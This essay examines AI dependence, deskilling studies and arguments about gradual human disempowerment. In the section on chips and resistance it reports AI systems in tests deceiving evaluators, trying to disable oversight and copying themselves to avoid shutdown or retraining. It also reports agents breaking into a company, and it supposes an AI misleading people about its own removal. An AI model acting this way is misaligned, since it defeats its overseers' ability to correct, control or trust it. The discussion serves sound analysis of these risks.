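Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same process from the managers' point of view. A firm first lets AI write emails, then supervise departments, then run supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Because AI now sets the pace of business, the firm needs more AI to keep up. Its people gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. People's livelihoods would depend on the AI systems, so turning them off would be like turning off the power grid.

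The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks weaker systems already put people under this kind of pressure. Students use AI for their assignments because other students do, and programmers use it because others would otherwise undercut their rates. He also imagines a company director with an AI adviser that is faster and better informed than the director. Its advice is repeatedly good, the director's rivals have similar advisers, and eventually the director's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead".

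A general who relies on AI only to keep up with an enemy could give it up under a treaty that the enemy also kept. A treaty wouldn't help a city whose hospitals and food deliveries run on software that nobody understands. Before the city could stop using that software, it would have to train people and build something simpler.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this dependence, yet they also recommend that governments adopt AI weapons and carefully bring AI into military command, because they expect national strength to depend on it. The warning and the recommendation are consistent if rivals leave no alternative, but then even people who fully understand the danger may add to it.

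Both accounts are forecasts, and neither measures how quickly dependence grows. Relying on an adviser that is usually right also isn't regrettable in itself. People are generally better off following their doctors' advice, even though they don't understand most of it.

### Would everyone lose control?

A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned a wage, the people who owned the companies and data centres would still receive AI's earnings. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also still choose which films and news to pay for. A few people would probably end up with most of the power.

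It is hard to see how those few would then lose power. Perhaps a few dozen people would control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems told them the truth, they would know that they were about to lose control. They would be few enough to negotiate, and dealing with each other repeatedly would make cooperation easier. The critic guesses that a future in which AI does what its owners want but all humans lose power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its owners want.

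This is a good answer to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it gives much less comfort to someone who lives on his wages. A few hundred owners could choose to rebuild an economy that needs him, but he can't make that choice for them. Shares would protect him only if he owned some, and the poorer half of Americans own only about 1% of the country's shares.

The same critic suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear, because gradual change would give them time to learn and AI could help them. Collingridge's dilemma makes this difficult, since gradual change also gives people more time to build their lives around the technology. They may also recognise a problem and still fail to act on it. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades but have responded slowly.

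*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct a more convincing version of the danger. In that version, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve its users either. People who use it freely get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, for example that a machine's projects are as worthwhile as a person's. Those who object use less AI, start fewer companies and lose influence. Competition selects among beliefs as well as products, so fewer and fewer people would want to stop relying on AI.

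Another objection, from Jedlička, is that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. People have also organised to resist new technologies, and their resistance has changed what happened next. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist, because people act on what they expect. A false rumour, for example, can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He calls a sudden break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

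He is surely right that people will resist, but he doesn't estimate how strong their resistance would be. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance will work less well as AI replaces more people. Both views could then be correct about different periods, and people who wanted to limit their dependence on AI would have a better chance if they started while others still needed their work.

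### What happens to people's skills

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen live. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

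| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Those that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

If their detection rate hadn't fallen, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After statistical adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

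However, the researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so some endoscopists may have been hurried or tired.

Experienced doctors would be unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. If the software caused the fall in their detection rate, they may have got used to waiting for it to point things out. They might then recover quickly once it was gone, but the study didn't follow them long enough to find out. Even at the lower rate, they could still do colonoscopies without AI, though they would miss some growths they used to find.

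The review found no other study that measured this loss directly, but there is some evidence against it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from the software over time. It is also unclear how much the software helps. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, randomised trials found that it raised detection, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on this. If the benefit is small, a hospital whose doctors had kept their skills would lose little by removing the software.

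AI may do more lasting damage to beginners than to experienced programmers, who can fall back on what they already know if they stop using it. Beginners who rely on AI may never learn the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 programmers had to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the half with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. This was one short task, and the programmers who used AI might have caught up later.

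Suppose a profession has 100,000 members spread evenly across 40-year careers, so 2,500 retire each year. AI takes over the beginners' work, and the profession stops training new people. After ten years it has 75,000 members. If it then trained 5,000 people a year, twice as many as before, it would need another ten years to recover. After 30 years without training, it would have only 25,000 members, all within ten years of retirement, and they would have to teach everyone else. An agreement to stop using AI would not shorten the time needed to rebuild the profession.

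### People who have had to do without AI

Some firms have already gone back to using people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Also in 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after a union disputed its claim that a voice bot had reduced the work.

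So a firm can cut back on AI by itself and survive, at least while plenty of people still know how to do the job. But in both cases AI had worked less well than the firm hoped, so the firm lost little by giving some of it up. Neither case shows what would happen to a firm that gave up AI when it was a real advantage.

Outages test dependence on AI briefly. When ChatGPT failed for much of 10 June 2025, its users could wait or try a competitor. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days, which is too long for most businesses to wait. But other companies' models were still available, so the suspension tested customers' dependence on one product rather than on AI in general.

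Italy is a better test because the whole country lost a service that other countries kept. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

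Part of the recovery may have come from Italians evading the block, since their use of tools to bypass internet restrictions also rose. The result is also old. ChatGPT had been out for only four months, so Italian programmers had little time to forget how to work without it, and coding tools now do far more of a programmer's work.

In all of these cases, people elsewhere kept using AI. A firm or country that stopped could buy what it needed from others, as Sri Lanka did when its rice harvest failed. Nobody has tested a joint exit, which would remove the pressure from rivals but also that outside help.

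### AI beside the earlier technologies

| | Farming | Muskets in New Zealand | Synthetic fertiliser | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge over rivals | More people on the same land | Decisive by the 1820s | Larger harvests | Large in some weapons, uneven in firms |
| Harm if all adopt | Probably shorter, less healthy people at first | Most deaths came before all had guns | Pollution, against food for billions | Disputed |
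| Lost skills | Foraging, over generations | Few | Composting and use of manure | Early and conflicting signs |
| Population or capital built on it | Far more people than foraging could feed | Little | Nearly half of humanity | Data centres and software, but no extra population |
| Number of suppliers | Every farming household | Many traders | Many factories | Very few makers of advanced chips |
| Speed | Thousands of years | About 20 years | Several decades | Years |

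The population row explains most of why people couldn't give up farming or fertiliser, and AI has nothing comparable yet. If everyone switched off their AI systems next month, investors would lose a lot of money and many firms would have a bad year, but most people could go back to working much as they did in 2022. The investors would oppose the shutdown, as Sri Lanka's farmers and plantations opposed the fertiliser ban.

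Dependence on AI could come to resemble dependence on nitrogen fertiliser, even if AI did not increase the population. If automated systems planned most of the world's food deliveries and nobody knew how to do it without them, people could starve when the systems stopped. This dependence would be as real as the dependence on fertiliser, and it might be as welcome if the systems delivered more food at a lower price.

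Rapid adoption makes dependence on AI easier to undo in one way and harder in another. Nearly everyone who did their job without AI is still alive and could do it again, whereas a farmer whose ancestors had planted wheat for 500 years had no relatives who could teach him to forage. But if AI takes over a trade within a few years, people may come to depend on it before anyone has measured what they are losing.

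### Harm during the transition

Some people who expect slow change take comfort from history, because earlier technologies eventually made people richer and healthier. David Manheim replies in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* that farming and industry first harmed most of the people they affected, though he accepts the long-run benefits. On his account, farming worsened health for about ten thousand years, and industry led to roughly a century of dangerous factories and polluted, disease-ridden towns, where death rates rose in the mid-1800s.

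The evidence on early farmers' health is weaker than he implies. He also says that more than a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is far too high. That figure is closer to the share of workers who were in manufacturing of any kind, much of which took place in homes and small workshops. But the high death rates in industrial towns are well established and are enough to support his argument.

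Vaccines, sanitation, refrigerators and bicycles helped people almost from the start. Manheim thinks this is because they meet a need directly, while a technology that changes how people produce things or organise themselves tends to help the powerful first. AI belongs mostly in the second group. A commenter replied that electricity and the telephone also changed production but spread with much less harm.

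Manheim recognises that two clear cases can't establish a rule. He got three further candidates, including writing and iron, by asking ChatGPT what he admits was a leading question. If AI has produced at least a moderately good future by 2040, he gives only two-to-one odds that people will widely agree it was clearly harmful for a time.

For the Moloch argument, it matters most when people would want to give up the technology. People living through a bad transition have good reason to want to, and most of them die before the benefits arrive. Their descendants get the benefits and don't want to go back. With farming, the bad period lasted so long that the population grew too large to live without it while people were still suffering. If AI's bad period lasted only a few years, the skills and institutions of the old economy would mostly still exist, so people could go back if they could agree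 to. But a short bad period might also persuade them to wait for the gains.

### Chips, resistance and help

AI depends on unusually few suppliers. As Aguirre explains, one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Only a few companies design them. Chipmakers could build chips that stop working after a set amount of computation unless someone renews a licence. If governments agreed to give up the most powerful AI, or to reduce it gradually, they could do so through these companies. Nobody could have stopped farming this way, because it didn't depend on a few companies.

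This would work less well for AI that people already have. Existing chips would keep running until they wore out, and anyone with a copy of a smaller model can run it on ordinary hardware. Because supply is concentrated, a few governments and companies can also cut others off, so some users could lose AI whether or not they wanted to give it up.

Unlike a musket, advanced AI might act to prevent its own removal. Aguirre notes that in some tests, AI systems have deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight, or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown or retraining. Researchers designed many of these situations to bring out such behaviour, and today's systems need people to keep the electricity on. But OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026, so unwanted actions don't always stay inside a test. A much more capable system could make it impossible to give up AI, even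 if every government wanted to and still had people who could do the work.

AI could also make it easier for groups to give up their dependence on it together. It might check whether each side was keeping an agreement, find terms that suited everyone, or warn leaders early that they were losing control. Earlier technologies, such as the plough, offered little help of this kind.

Both possibilities depend on how far people can trust the systems. A trustworthy AI could help people negotiate its removal and would then allow it. An AI that aimed to stay in use might give bad advice about its removal, and people who had come to rely on it might not notice. It would therefore be safer to keep a way of checking any agreement without relying on the AI it covers.

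### Could good values survive the competition?

Suppose people ended up with AI systems that faithfully did what their owners wanted. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether competition would still eliminate things like leisure, beauty and concern for the weak. He thinks human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with machines, but that people might still use very capable AI to pursue human values. Similarly, a parent can hire a guard to protect his children without being good at fighting himself, and the guard's work still serves the parent's values.

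Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate two remaining dangers. The first is the familiar trap that every party would like to escape. For example, rival groups might race to colonise space and waste most of what they found, though all of them would rather go slowly.

The second danger is that competition favours some values over others, even if no party regrets the result. People sometimes dismiss this by assuming that good agents can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy works. On this assumption, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible can compete without either having an advantage, because both need resources first and can gather them in the same way, differing only in what they do with them at the end.

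The assumption fails if a rival values the competition itself. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that only want to grow and consume. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would have to give that up to copy them. Foragers faced a milder version of this problem, since they could match the farmers' numbers only by giving up foraging.

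A treaty wouldn't stop the locusts, because they would gain nothing by signing it. The person who wants happiness and the machine that wants paperclips would both gain by slowing down, because each wants something left at the end.

Nobody knows whether such values would arise, or whether waste would bring an advantage in space. One commenter on the talk thought defence was about 80% likely to be easier than attack there. Whoever reached a galaxy first could then keep it, and the locusts would stop gaining ground once the empty space ran out. On that view, leaving them alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to restrain competition a good deal, despite the risks. Anyone who accepts the commenter's estimate would have to weigh that 20% loss against the chance that whoever had the power to stop the locusts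 would misuse it.
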